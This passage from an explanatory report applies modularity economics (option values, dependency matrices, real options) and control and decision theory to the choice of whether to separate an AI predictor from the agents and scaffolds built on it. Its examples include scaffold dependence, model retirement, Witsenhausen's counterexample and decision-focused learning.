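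Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, show that updating a model can make it perform worse with a scaffold that fitted the old version. They had an AI system repeatedly revise the scaffold around a small language model, which raised the model's success rate on seven office and programming tasks, such as auditing a payroll, from 29.2 to 78.0 percent. When they then trained the small model on successful runs by a stronger one, its success rate with the revised scaffold fell to 63.1 percent. The same kind of training had raised the success rate with the original, plain scaffold from 29.2 to 35.5 percent.

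The retrained model had picked up useful knowledge, but also the stronger model's way of planning, which it could not carry out reliably. In one payroll audit it worked out the right answer, then kept checking it and never submitted it. The revised scaffold suited the way the small model worked before retraining. The stronger model still succeeded 93.6 percent of the time with the same scaffold, so a scaffold tuned to one model may still work for a more capable one. Yu and colleagues also found a method that raised success slightly, to 79.7 percent, in which the stronger model rewrote only the steps where the small model had gone wrong.

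### Training on the agents' own work

The feedback loop in the six-part example has a close parallel in coding agents. Developers often train a model on records of agents solving programming problems, and most of the public records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested such models with other scaffolds. One model solved 49.7 percent of 500 real software problems with OpenHands, but only 20.4 percent with a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines. Another scored 8.4 percent with a scaffold that could not read its command format, although the model it was based on had scored 18.4 percent with the same scaffold.

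Part of the first model's 29-point drop is unrelated to its extra training, because a minimal scaffold gives any model less help. Its base version, which did not have the extra training, also dropped, from 25.2 to 14.0 percent. The base version lost 44 percent of its successes, and the trained model lost 59 percent. The extra training did make the model more dependent on its scaffold, but by less than the full drop suggests.

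*CoTrace* (2026) reports a clearer case. Fine-tuning reduced a model's success on a set of software repairs from 34.7 to 24.7 percent when the model used an outside scaffold. The fine-tuned model reached 35.0 percent with a scaffold that its developers had adapted alongside it. It ended 155 tasks without submitting a repair under the outside scaffold, compared with 64 under the adapted one. Developers can also train a model and scaffold together on purpose, and *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) calls the result a "model-harness pair". In that study, removing the tools and checks that had evolved with the model lowered its success rate by up to 7.7 points.

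This kind of dependence is not inevitable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one model's abilities transferred well across eight scaffold configurations with very different prompts and tools. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold tuned to GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting also improved results in all five other configurations tested. But it added 7.3 points at the setting it was tuned for and only 2.3 at the settings just above and below, so some of the gain depended even on how long the same model reasoned. The content of the training data also matters. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on a small set of runs that included explicit plans, all from one scaffold, and its performance improved on scaffolds it had not been trained on.

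### Replacing the model behind the interface

AI companies regularly retire old models, which tests how well applications built on them cope with a replacement. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. An estimated 82 percent of the switches to another model came after the shutdown date, although only some of these repaired a product that had stopped working. Because of how its error handling was set up, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" for every dog once its model was gone.

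The amount of work depended on how closely an application was tied to the model. Applications that only sent prompts typically needed 6 new lines of code, agents with tools needed 63, and applications with their own fine-tuned model needed almost 700, because their developers had to tune a new model. Six lines may be too few, however, since only 4.5 percent of developers mentioned tests for checking that the application still behaved as before.

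A better average score is not enough to show that a replacement is safe. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave 900 prompts to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 8.3 percent of the prompts, with a success rate at least 20 points lower on each. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but hardly at all when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Such differences can stop a scaffold that expects an exact format, even though a person might not notice them.

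In many products, replacing the model does little damage. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts for GPT-4.1 brought its pass rate to 100 percent. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system, handling 5.3 million chats a month, whose model had to be replaced. With the old prompt, several candidates gave more correct answers than the original model, but two others failed because they could not keep to the required output format.

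A text interface therefore lets developers replace a model, usually with some testing and repair. The matrix gives the same mark to an agent that fails 2 percent of its tests after a change and to one that stops working. Propagation cost also counts a remote, indirect link as much as a direct one. The matrix is therefore best for comparing designs and finding loops, and is a poor guide to how much repair a change will require.

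### Filling in the matrix

Baldwin later acknowledged that the matrix takes a lot of work to fill in. For most products, someone has to list every task or decision and ask the people involved whose work they rely on, and those people may not realize how much they know. Few companies think this is worth the disruption, so most wait for hidden dependencies to turn up as bugs and delays. The method also requires a working system, or at least a detailed design, but a team choosing between separated and integrated designs would like to know the dependencies before it builds either.

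Cai and Sullivan's *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* offers a partial solution. Designers list their decisions, the options for each, and the rules about which options fit together. A program then works out which decisions might have to change when another does. The resulting matrices revealed mistakes in previously published matrices, including one of Cai and Sullivan's own. Cai and Sullivan also noticed that Baldwin and Clark's formula for the value of a module leaves out the cost of indirect changes. But the program needed minutes to hours for even a small design, and it can only use rules that somebody has written down. The sprinkler's developers could not have listed their dependence on a flaw in the forecaster, because they didn't know about it.

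With a prototype, a team can find many of these hidden dependencies by putting a different version of the predictor behind the same interface, leaving the agents unchanged, and running each agent's tests many times. Any agent that gets worse depends on the old predictor's behaviour, and the team should record both the dependency and how much worse the agent gets. The team should test more than one replacement, because a stronger predictor may hide a dependency by improving the agent's results in other ways. To find where the predictor depends on the agents, the team can trace where the next training run gets its data, including any logs, ratings or corrections that come from the agents.

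## Valuing the option to build many agents on one predictor

A dependency matrix helps a team find out which parts it can replace without disturbing the others, but it doesn't measure what that freedom is worth. Baldwin and Clark estimate its value by treating each new version of a module as a gamble in which the designer keeps the result only if it is an improvement. They call the estimate the module's *net option value*. Amounts below without a named source are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

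### The best of several attempts

Suppose a company already has a program that schedules house painters and pays for an attempt at a better one. It expects the difference in value between the new version and the old one to follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, called the *technical potential*, or sigma. Half the time the new version is worse, so the company keeps the old one and loses only what it paid for the attempt. The other half of the time it gains 80 on average. The attempt is therefore worth 40 before costs, even though the new version is no better on average.

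If the company pays for several attempts and keeps the best, it does better still. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, write Q(*k*) for the expected best of *k* attempts made in parallel. With a standard deviation of 1, and counting the old version as zero, the values are:

| Attempts (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(*k*) | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.54 |

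With a sigma of 100, the second attempt adds 28 to the expected result, the third adds 21, and the tenth only about 5.

The size of the module also matters. If a module involves *n* separate design tasks with independent uncertainty, their variances add, so the module's spread is sigma times the square root of *n*. A module with four times as many tasks therefore has twice the spread.

The company also has to pay for its attempts, at a cost of *c* each. If other modules rely on details of the one it replaces, it has to rework them as well, at a cost of *Z*. The net option value is what remains under the best choice of *k*:

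Net option value = the maximum over *k* of [sigma × √*n* × Q(*k*) − *c* × *k* − *Z*]

If the result is negative for every *k*, the company makes no attempts and the option is worth nothing. Clark and Baldwin call the property that determines *Z* a module's "visibility". *Z* is zero for a hidden module and very large for design rules that everybody follows.

According to Clark and Baldwin, the formula applies only when the outcome is uncertain beforehand, people can rank the results afterwards and reject the bad ones, attempts cost money, and using a design in one place doesn't use it up. Software usually meets these conditions. For an AI agent, the condition most likely to fail is being able to reject a bad result, because a trial can do lasting damage.

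### Splitting a design into modules

An integrated design with *N* tasks has a spread of sigma × √*N*, so one attempt at replacing it is worth 0.40 × sigma × √*N*. If designers split it into *J* equal modules, each has *N*/*J* tasks and a spread of sigma × √(*N*/*J*), so one attempt at replacing a module is worth 1/√*J* as much as an attempt at the whole. One attempt at each of the *J* modules is therefore worth √*J* times as much in total. Four modules double the value and nine triple it. The ratio is the same for any number of attempts, provided that a full set of module attempts costs no more than an attempt at the whole.

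The gain comes from not having to accept the bad parts with the good. Baldwin (2017), in *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*, uses a computer with four components, each of which has an even chance of coming out $20 better or $20 worse after a redesign. If two improve and two get worse, the redesign of an integrated computer is worth nothing, whereas the owner of a modular one keeps the two good components and gains $40. Over all sixteen possible combinations, the average gain is $15 for the integrated computer and $40 for the modular one. (The ratio is more than 2 here because a coin toss is not a bell curve.)

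The cost of writing the rules that make modules fit together limits how far designers should split a system. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, include this cost and expect it to rise with the number of modules. Suppose one attempt at the integrated design is worth 40 and each module adds 5 to the cost of the rules. Sixteen modules are then worth 160 before that cost and 80 after it, which is the most the designers can get. With 64 modules, the rules cost as much as the options are worth.

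The square root also depends on modules succeeding or failing independently. Rodrigues and Armada (2006) point out in *The Valuation of Modular Projects* that this assumption is convenient but unrealistic. In their model, splitting a system into perfectly correlated modules that are as risky as the whole is worthwhile only if the modules are cheaper to make or more valuable. In Baldwin and Clark's simpler setting, the multiplier becomes √(*J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)), where *r* is the correlation between modules. With four modules and a correlation of 0.5, splitting raises the value by 26 percent instead of doubling it.

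Separating a single agent from its predictor produces only two modules, so even with no correlation the multiplier would be about 1.4. Any larger gain requires more agents.

### Moving prediction into a shared module

Splitting is one of six changes that Baldwin and Clark call *modular operators*. The others are substituting one module for another, augmenting a system with a new module, excluding a module, inverting, and porting a module to another system. In their examples from the history of computing, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, augmented the personal computer, and users later substituted Lotus 1-2-3 and then Microsoft Excel for it. Similarly, a company is substituting when it replaces its rain forecaster and augmenting when it adds an agent to cancel sports days.

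*Inversion* moves a function that several modules perform separately into one shared module. Separating prediction from action is an inversion if several agents already contain their own forecasters. It avoids duplicated work but reduces the number of experiments, because each agent can no longer have the forecaster that suits it best.

Imagine that the sprinkler controller, the tent-rental program, the painters' scheduler and the school's program each have a built-in forecaster. A new version has a spread of 100 in its value to each agent and costs 10 to try. If each team works alone, its best plan is to try five versions, for a net value of 67, or 268 for all four teams. What happens when they share a forecaster depends on how similar their needs are:

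| Arrangement | Attempts in the best plan | Total net value |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate forecasters | 20 (5 each) | 268 |
| One shared forecaster, identical needs | 18 | 548 |
| One shared forecaster, unrelated needs | 10 | 208 |

If the four agents have identical needs, every attempt benefits all of them, so it is worth trying many more versions than each team would alone. If their needs are unrelated, a version that suits the sprinkler may be useless to the school, so the teams settle for the best compromise and make half as many attempts. In this example, sharing is worthwhile as long as the agents' needs are at least weakly correlated (above about 0.15).

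That calculation leaves out *Z*, the cost of retesting and adjusting the agents when the forecaster changes. This cost arises because a shared forecaster is visible to all the agents, whereas the separate forecasters were hidden inside their own agents. If each agent costs 25 to retest and adjust, *Z* is 100, and the teams with unrelated needs are left with 108. Inversion makes the next agent cheaper to build but the predictor more expensive to replace, so a developer should be fairly confident in the predictor before many agents rely on it.

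### A worked valuation

Suppose a developer already has a shared predictor and uses it to build agents for new applications. For each application, let sigma be 100 and *n* be 1, and let *Z* be zero because agents are hidden modules. Writing and testing each agent costs 5. The tenth attempt adds slightly more than 5 to the expected result and the eleventh slightly less, so the best plan is to make ten attempts and keep the best agent. The developer's expected gain per application is then 154 before costs and about 104 after them.

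Integrated design would compare poorly if we assumed that every attempt required training a new predictor, at a cost of 60, and then spending 5 on the agent. A single attempt would cost 65 and be worth only 40, so the developer would make none. Separation would then appear to be worth the full 104 per application.

But few developers would start from nothing each time. They could take a general agent that somebody has already trained to act, and adapt it to each application. If an adaptation costs 8, the best plan is seven attempts, worth about 79:

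| What each attempt requires | Cost per attempt | Attempts in the best plan | Value per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent on the existing predictor | 5 | 10 | 104 |
| Adapting an existing general agent | 8 | 7 | 79 |
| A new predictor and a new agent | 65 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with adapting the general agent, separation is worth about 25 per application, not 104. If an agent built on the separate predictor performs worse by more than that, the developer should adapt the general agent instead. If adapting also costs 5, separation has no advantage in option value, and any loss of performance counts against it. Reuse is valuable in both designs, so it favors separation only to the extent that the separate predictor is cheaper to reuse.

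The number of applications matters if nobody has trained the predictor yet but the general agent already exists. If the predictor costs 60 and each application returns 25, it takes three applications to recover the cost. If separation also lowers performance by an amount worth 12 per application, it takes five. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues against using large language models for every business task, gives a similar rule for modular AI systems. It divides the extra cost of building the system by the saving on each use, including the cost of errors avoided, to find how many uses are needed to break even.

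Planned applications also often go unbuilt. McGregor, Monteith and Zhang note in *Quantifying Value in Software Product Line Design* that many attempts to save money by reusing software failed, and some raised costs, because developers paid to make parts reusable and the expected uses never came. If each of five planned applications has an even chance of being built, together they are worth about 61 on average before any loss of performance, which barely covers the cost of the predictor. But waiting until demand is certain can also add costs, because adding a point of variation to finished software can mean changing its whole architecture.

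### When the agents share the same flaws

The ten attempts in the example were independent, but agents that use one predictor share its mistakes. If the predictor is badly wrong about storms, all ten versions of the painters' scheduler may be bad in the same way, and picking the best of them won't help much.

Suppose a share *rho* of the variance in an agent's value comes from the predictor, and the rest from the agent's own design. The values of two agents on the same predictor then have a correlation of rho. Choosing between agents doesn't change the shared part, which averages zero, so the developer gains only from the variation in the agents' own designs. The expected best of *k* attempts is therefore √(1 − rho) times what it would be if they were independent. With a rho of 0.5, this is 71 percent, and ten attempts are worth 109 before costs instead of 154.

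This scaling is exact if the developer must use one of the agents. A developer that can reject them all when the predictor turns out badly does slightly better, and ten attempts are then worth 112. Those ten attempts cost 50, and the best plan is now to make only seven, for a net value of about 66 instead of 104.

Adapting a general agent has the same problem, because every adaptation starts from the same weights. If rho is also 0.5 for the adaptations, the best plan for adapting is worth about 50, and the advantage of separation falls from 25 to 15 per application. If the adaptations were somehow independent while the agents on the shared predictor were not, adapting would be worth more, at 79 compared with 66. A developer therefore needs to know how correlated the results are in both designs. It could estimate this by building several agents each way and checking whether they fail on the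 same cases.

A flaw in a shared predictor can also make different applications fail at the same time. Suppose 20 agents in different businesses each fail on 5 percent of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day, and the chance that all 20 fail together is negligible. If every failure comes from the predictor, all 20 fail together on one day in 20, on average, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so adding up the net option values would not reveal the difference. But 20 failures on the same day can do more than 20 times the damage of a single failure, especially if the agents normally cover for one another.

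Baldwin's formula for a platform adds up the values of the options and multiplies the total by 1 if the platform is present and 0 if it is not. Baldwin concludes that managers can encourage "crazy departures from the status quo" in the optional parts as long as they protect the platform from harm. For a predictor, this means experimenting freely with agents but being much more careful about changing the predictor. Keeping a second predictor, trained on different data, would reduce the risk of all the agents failing together, but the developer would have to pay for it, losing some of the savings from sharing.

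### Waiting, or keeping a copy

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that some choices remove later options, using the example of building on wild land. A developer who can't undo the building, and who will learn more about the land's value later, has a reason to wait that an ordinary comparison of average benefits leaves out.

A company faces a similar choice if it can integrate its predictor into one agent by training it further, which overwrites the predictor's weights. Suppose integrating would raise the agent's value by 50, and there is an even chance that other applications for the separate predictor, worth 75 in total, will turn up next year. If the company has to make a permanent decision today, it should integrate, because staying separate is worth only 37.5 on average. But suppose it can wait a year, which would reduce the gain from integrating by 5. It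 can then integrate and gain 45 if no applications appear, or stay separate and gain 75 if they do. Waiting is therefore worth 60 on average, which is better than integrating today.

But unlike a valley, a predictor can be copied. The company can store the original weights, integrate today for a gain of 50, and use the copy if the other applications appear. If updating the stored copy then costs 20, it adds 55 in half of all cases, so the plan is worth 77.5 minus the cost of storage. Archiving is better than waiting as long as the update costs less than about 55.

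A saved copy of the predictor preserves much of the same option without giving up the extra performance of an integrated agent, which weakens the case for running a separated design today just to keep options open. But a company that trained prediction and action together from the start has no separate predictor to save. Weights alone may not be enough, because the company also needs the interface, the data for an update, software that can still run the model, and people who understand it. A stored predictor becomes less useful as the world changes, and once updating it costs as much as the new applications are worth, the option is no longer worth using. Going back to the saved predictor also can't reverse anything the integrated agent has already done.

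*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, wait and then decide, or run a small pilot that teaches it how to use later models. An early deployment benefits from only part of later progress in AI, and how much depends on how easily the firm can replace the model inside it. More uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, but it doesn't change the value of deploying immediately, which depends only on the average amount of progress.

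Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specializes in AI, illustrates the model with invented numbers in which today's best AI has a capability of 1. If the expected capability next period is 1.8, and a deployed system captures only 20 percent of the improvement, deploying now has a value of −0.098. Waiting is worth 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the system captures 80 percent, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. The share at which deploying becomes best depends on how fast the firm expects AI to improve:

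| Expected capability next period | Share of progress a deployment must capture |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 73% |

Moderate progress makes a flexible deployment more attractive because it can take advantage of more improvements. Rapid progress raises the requirement again, because a firm that has learned from a pilot can buy something much better next period. This pattern depends on the numbers used and is not a general law. The model also assumes that flexibility is free, although Tewari acknowledges that it can add cost, delay and complexity.

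A pilot is worth paying for only if the firm can still use what it learns after changing models. Tests of answer quality, knowledge of which cases need human judgment, and reliable access to data will still be useful then, unlike a polished demonstration that depends on one model's quirks. A developer who is unsure whether to separate prediction from action could pilot both designs on one application and keep the tests.

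### A parallel from the internet

Network engineers have faced a similar choice. A network can carry data regardless of its purpose and leave services to the computers at its edges, or it can provide services from the centre. *The Real Options Approach to Standards for Building Network-based Services*, by Gaynor, Bradner and colleagues, applies Baldwin and Clark's reasoning to this decision. In the first kind of network, anybody can try a new service without asking permission. The paper's example is Tim Berners-Lee, who might never have created the web if he had needed approval from a network authority.

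A central service is usually cheaper to run. Their rule is to leave a service at the edges if market uncertainty times Q(*n*) exceeds the cost advantage of the centre, where *n* is the number of competing experiments. Their version of Q has no fallback at zero, but this makes little difference once there are several experiments. They also find that most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so experiments. A predictor is like the simple network, and the agents built on it are like the services at the edges. An integrated system is like the central service, except that its advantage is better performance rather than lower cost.

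The advantage of the edges can disappear over time. As companies learn what customers want, the experiments become more alike and the best one stands out less. With ten experiments in each generation of a service, and uncertainty that halves each generation, the total benefit of experimenting cannot exceed about three times the initial uncertainty. A central design with a larger cost advantage than that is the better choice however long the experiments continue. If uncertainty declines more slowly, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level, the total benefit grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed cost advantage.

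Gaynor and colleagues therefore favour standards that allow both arrangements. Email started on individual computers, and much of it later moved to central services such as Hotmail. The telephone network began with almost all its intelligence at the centre and later allowed more sophisticated equipment in offices. An AI developer could follow email's path by experimenting with separate agents while nobody knows which ones people want, then training an integrated version of the few that succeed. New technology can make it uncertain again what people want, so the developer would be wise to keep the interface between the predictor and the agents.

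### How far to trust the numbers

The best-known use of the formula is a thought experiment on IBM's System/360. Baldwin and Clark calculated that a modular system of this kind could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one.

Splitting alone can't produce that multiple, because it would take 625 equal modules. One way to reach it is to split the system into 25 modules, which multiplies its value by five, and to make about 27 attempts at each module instead of one, which multiplies the value by five again. This calculation ignores the cost of the attempts and assumes that the modules are independent. It shows how quickly the options can multiply, but it doesn't measure what IBM gained, and an AI developer shouldn't expect a similar gain from a single boundary between a predictor and its agents. Rodrigues and Armada add that some of the apparent value of modularity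 comes from having two designs to choose from, a choice that a company could also get by making two integrated designs.

Adding up the values of separate modules also assumes that each change is useful alone. Baldwin later doubted this, because one change may be worthless without another. Suppose a new forecaster reports how much rain will fall instead of just the chance of rain. The sprinkler program can't use the amounts, so the new forecaster looks no better than the old one. A new sprinkler program that needs amounts fails with the old forecaster. A company that tests one module at a time would reject both, even if together they would save half its water. Training an integrated design can find such combinations more easily because it changes everything together. Baldwin also found that the operators were "never much used in practice", partly because people tend to think about changes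 to a complex system in groups, not one at a time.

The formula can also understate the cost of a change, because it leaves out the indirect effects that Cai and Sullivan noticed. In the example of the four agents with unrelated needs, *Z* was 100, leaving 108 of the shared forecaster's option value. If adjusting each agent also required work costing 25 in another program, *Z* would be 200 and only 8 would be left. A high propagation cost suggests that this may happen. Sharman and Yassine (2007), in *Architectural valuation using the design structure matrix and real options theory*, use the matrix to improve the estimate of visibility in systems without a clear hierarchy, and adjust for the size of modules and the cost of testing them.

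There have been few practical tests. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001), Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues applied the method to KWIC, a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to compare ways of dividing up software. Their results agreed with his conclusions. McGregor and colleagues tried a related formula on an imaginary line of nine products that shared 11 software components, and left tests on real projects for later. Agreement with an expert about a textbook program is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company would make more money by following the formula.

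The most serious problem is estimating sigma. A bank can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but a module has no such record. Practitioners who tried the method kept asking Baldwin where to get the number. She put off the question for about 15 years, hoping for a quick fix, then concluded that for many technologies there was no practical way to estimate it reliably. A developer could measure the spread among the first ten agents built on a predictor, but that measurement would not cover the uses nobody has thought of yet, which the argument for separation relies on most.

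The worked valuation changes a lot with sigma:

| Sigma | Separate predictor (5 per attempt) | Adapted general agent (8 per attempt) | Loss at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5 | 20.4 | 13 |
| 100 | 103.9 | 79.3 | 25 |
| 200 | 274.0 | 229.8 | 44 |

Baldwin responded to the problem by using results that hold for any probability distribution, such as the rule that several separate options are worth at least as much as one option on the whole bundle. A developer can bound the advantage of a separate predictor in a similar way. With the predictor, it could copy its rival's plan of seven attempts and save 3 on each, so its advantage is at least 21. The rival could copy the developer's plan of ten attempts and spend 3 more on each, so the advantage is at most 30. These limits hold for any distribution, as long as both kinds of attempt are equally likely to succeed.

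The developer then needs only the difference in cost per attempt and the number of versions it would really try. Most teams can estimate both more easily than sigma. If a team expects to save 3 per attempt and would build at most four versions of an agent, it can't justify losing more than 12 per application, however uncertain the future is.

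## Measuring the performance lost by separating prediction from decision

With unlimited data and computing power, an integrated system can perform at least as well as a separated one, because it can learn to forecast first and then act on the forecast. The difference in their performance is the loss from separation. This loss is provably zero for some problems, and for others it looks large only because the predictor passes on too little of what it has learned.

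### Where separation costs nothing

Control engineers have known since the 1960s that they can sometimes design an estimator and a controller separately and still get the best possible combination, a result called the *separation principle*. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) reviews the standard case, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and some noise. A quadratic cost grows with the square of each deviation from the target and the square of the control effort. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve.

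Under these conditions, the best estimator is a Kalman filter, which corrects a running estimate of the state whenever a new measurement arrives. The best controller multiplies that estimate by a factor that engineers can calculate from the dynamics and the objective function, without knowing how noisy the sensors are.

In a simple example, an estimator puts a water tank's level 10 litres below its target, with a standard deviation of 3 litres. One agent's loss is the square of the remaining gap plus the square of the amount it pumps. If it pumps *u* litres, its expected loss is (10 − *u*)² + 9 + *u*². The 9 is the estimate's variance and is the same for every *u*, so the agent should pump 5 litres, and would pump the same amount if the standard deviation were 30. A second agent's loss includes only a quarter of the square of the amount pumped, so it should pump 8 litres. Both agents need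 only the estimate of 10, and neither would gain by training its own estimator.

The argument works because the agent's actions don't change the uncertainty. Georgiou and Lindquist write that much of the early literature simply assumed this. A nonlinear control rule might in principle extract more information from the measurements than a linear one, and ruling that out takes careful mathematics when measurement and control are continuous. The difficulty disappears in the usual version with discrete time steps and when there is a short delay between measuring and acting. Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to noise with sudden jumps, for which the average of the states that fit the measurements replaces the Kalman filter's estimate.

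The separation principle also requires a controller that remembers its earlier measurements. Without that memory, separating prediction from decision can greatly reduce performance, even if the dynamics are linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

### When an action also carries information

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample with two controllers that can't communicate. Lu and Li (2026) describe the problem in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. An object starts at a random position on a line, with a mean of 0 and, in the classic version, a standard deviation of 5. The first controller measures the position exactly and can move the object, with a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance moved. The second controller measures the new position with noise that has a standard deviation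 of 1, then tries to move the object to zero. Its movements carry no penalty, but it incurs one equal to the square of the object's remaining distance from zero.

If the first controller does nothing, the second's errors cost about 0.96 on average. Moving the object by a fixed fraction of its distance from zero hardly helps. If the first controller instead moves every object to +5 or −5, depending on which side of zero it started on, the effort costs about 0.40 on average, and the second controller can then almost always tell where the object is, despite the noise. *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) lists later refinements with more steps, the best of which lowers the total cost to 0.167.

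A predictor trained only on objects that nobody had moved would estimate an object's position as 25/26 of the reading. For a reading of 4 it would estimate 3.85, even though an object that somebody has moved to +5 or −5 is almost certainly at +5. If the first controller started tidying while the predictor stayed the same, the total cost would rise to about 1.37, which is worse than doing nothing. A team that tested the new controller and the new predictor one at a time would therefore reject both. Baldwin saw this weakness in adding up the values of separate modules.

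A separated design can still use the trick if its interface lets the agent describe its own behaviour to the predictor. The scaffold could send the predictor the query "Given that the object is at +5 or −5 and the reading is 4, where is it?" When choosing an action, the scaffold would also have to account for how well the predictor will be able to infer the result.

Sharing information is even better where it is possible. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) studies longer chains of controllers, in which each middle controller reads its predecessor's signal and sends one to its successor through the same action. If every controller also receives all the earlier observations, Witsenhausen's original cost function falls to zero, because the last controller can work out the exact position and correct it without penalty. The same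 would be true of an agent whose scaffold kept a complete log and included it in each query.

Lu and Li calculated exactly when a linear rule is best. A linear rule is always best if the standard deviation of the starting positions is no more than half that of the noise. If it is 5, as in the classic version, a linear rule is best only when the penalty on effort is at least about 98 times the classic value. Signalling through actions is therefore most useful when there is a lot to communicate and the penalty on effort is small. This may often be true of software agents, which can easily give files consistent names or leave notes for a later step.

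### A forecast that leaves out the spread

Most of the apparent loss from separation can also come from a much simpler problem. Suppose daily demand for a shop's product follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit short costs the shop $9 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs $1. If the predictor supplies only the mean, the shop might order 100 units.

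It should order more. Another unit is worth ordering as long as the chance of needing it, times $9, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times $1. That holds until the shop has enough stock for 90 percent of days, which is about 126 units:

| Order | Average units short | Average units left over | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | $80 |
| 126 (the 90th percentile) | 0.9 | 26.9 | $35 |

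An integrated system trained to minimize the shop's costs would learn to order about 126 units, saving $45 a day compared with a system whose predictor supplies only the mean. The saving comes from using the whole distribution, not from training prediction and action together. If a separate predictor passes on the whole distribution, the scaffold can find the 90th percentile itself and save the same amount.

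The distribution is also more useful to other agents. A florist with the same demand might lose $9 on every unsold bunch and only $1 on every missed sale, and should therefore order the 10th percentile, about 74. With the distribution, the florist's average cost would be $35. With only the mean it would be $80, and with 126, the best order for the first shop, it would be about $240.

Liu (2026) explains in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that how much information the predictor must pass to the decision step depends on the decision. The mean is enough when costs are proportional to the uncertain quantity, as when a driver wants the route with the shortest average travel time. A shop ordering one product needs a single percentile of demand. For some decisions about several products, no set of predictions with one value per product leads to the best order.

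Even a full distribution for each quantity may not be enough. Suppose a warehouse supplies two shops like the first one and faces the same costs. If the shops' sales are unrelated, it should stock about 236 units, but if they always rise and fall together, it should stock about 251. Each shop's sales distribution is the same in both cases, so the warehouse manager must be able to ask for the distribution of total sales.

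The predicted distribution can also be wrong. If the predictor outputs a standard deviation of 10 when the correct value is 20, the first shop orders only 113 units and pays $44 a day. If it outputs 15, the shop orders 119 and pays $37. Halving the error reduces the extra daily cost from about $9 to $2.

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves a similar result for decisions with linear objectives, such as choosing a route. The average loss from small prediction errors grows with the square of the error. A small error changes the decision only if two options were almost equally good, so a wrong choice loses little. Halving the error halves both the chance of a wrong choice and the loss from making it. In simulations with three kinds of problem, the measured exponent was between 1.98 and 2.02. The result applies only to small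 errors and assumes that situations vary smoothly, but it suggests that the performance lost through separation can fall quickly as predictors improve.

It also lets the scaffold recover some performance without retraining the predictor. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues could use only a fixed number of simulated electricity prices to decide when to charge and discharge a battery. They generated more simulations where the uncertainty could change the decision, which reduced the avoidable cost by 30.8 percent compared with spreading the simulations evenly.

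### Training the predictor for the decision

When a predictor can't be accurate everywhere, it matters where it makes its mistakes. Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on a condition such as the weather. The true relationship is a curve, but the predictor is limited to a straight line. The line that fits the data best crosses the cost of 1 at the wrong point, so the driver takes the wrong road over a wide range of conditions. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses at the right point, and leads to almost perfect choices.

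*Decision-focused learning* trains the predictor to make its mistakes where they do little harm. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined the loss function that much of this research uses, known as the SPO loss. (A loss function is the score that training tries to minimize.) It is the true cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, minus the true cost of the best decision. If *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* the prediction and *w*\*(·) the best decision for a given list, then:

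SPO loss = *c* · *w*\*(*ĉ*) − *c* · *w*\*(*c*)

Suppose a driver is choosing between two roads, one of which always takes 30 minutes. If the other takes 20 minutes and the predictor predicts 28, the prediction is off by 8 minutes, but the driver still takes the faster road, so the SPO loss is zero. If the other road takes 29 minutes and the predictor predicts 31, the prediction is off by only 2 minutes, but the driver takes the slower road, so the SPO loss is 1 minute.

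This loss is hard to train on. Changing the prediction from 28 to 27 minutes doesn't change the decision, so the loss stays the same and gradient descent has no slope to follow when adjusting the weights. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore devised a smoother substitute called SPO+, and other researchers have since developed many alternatives.

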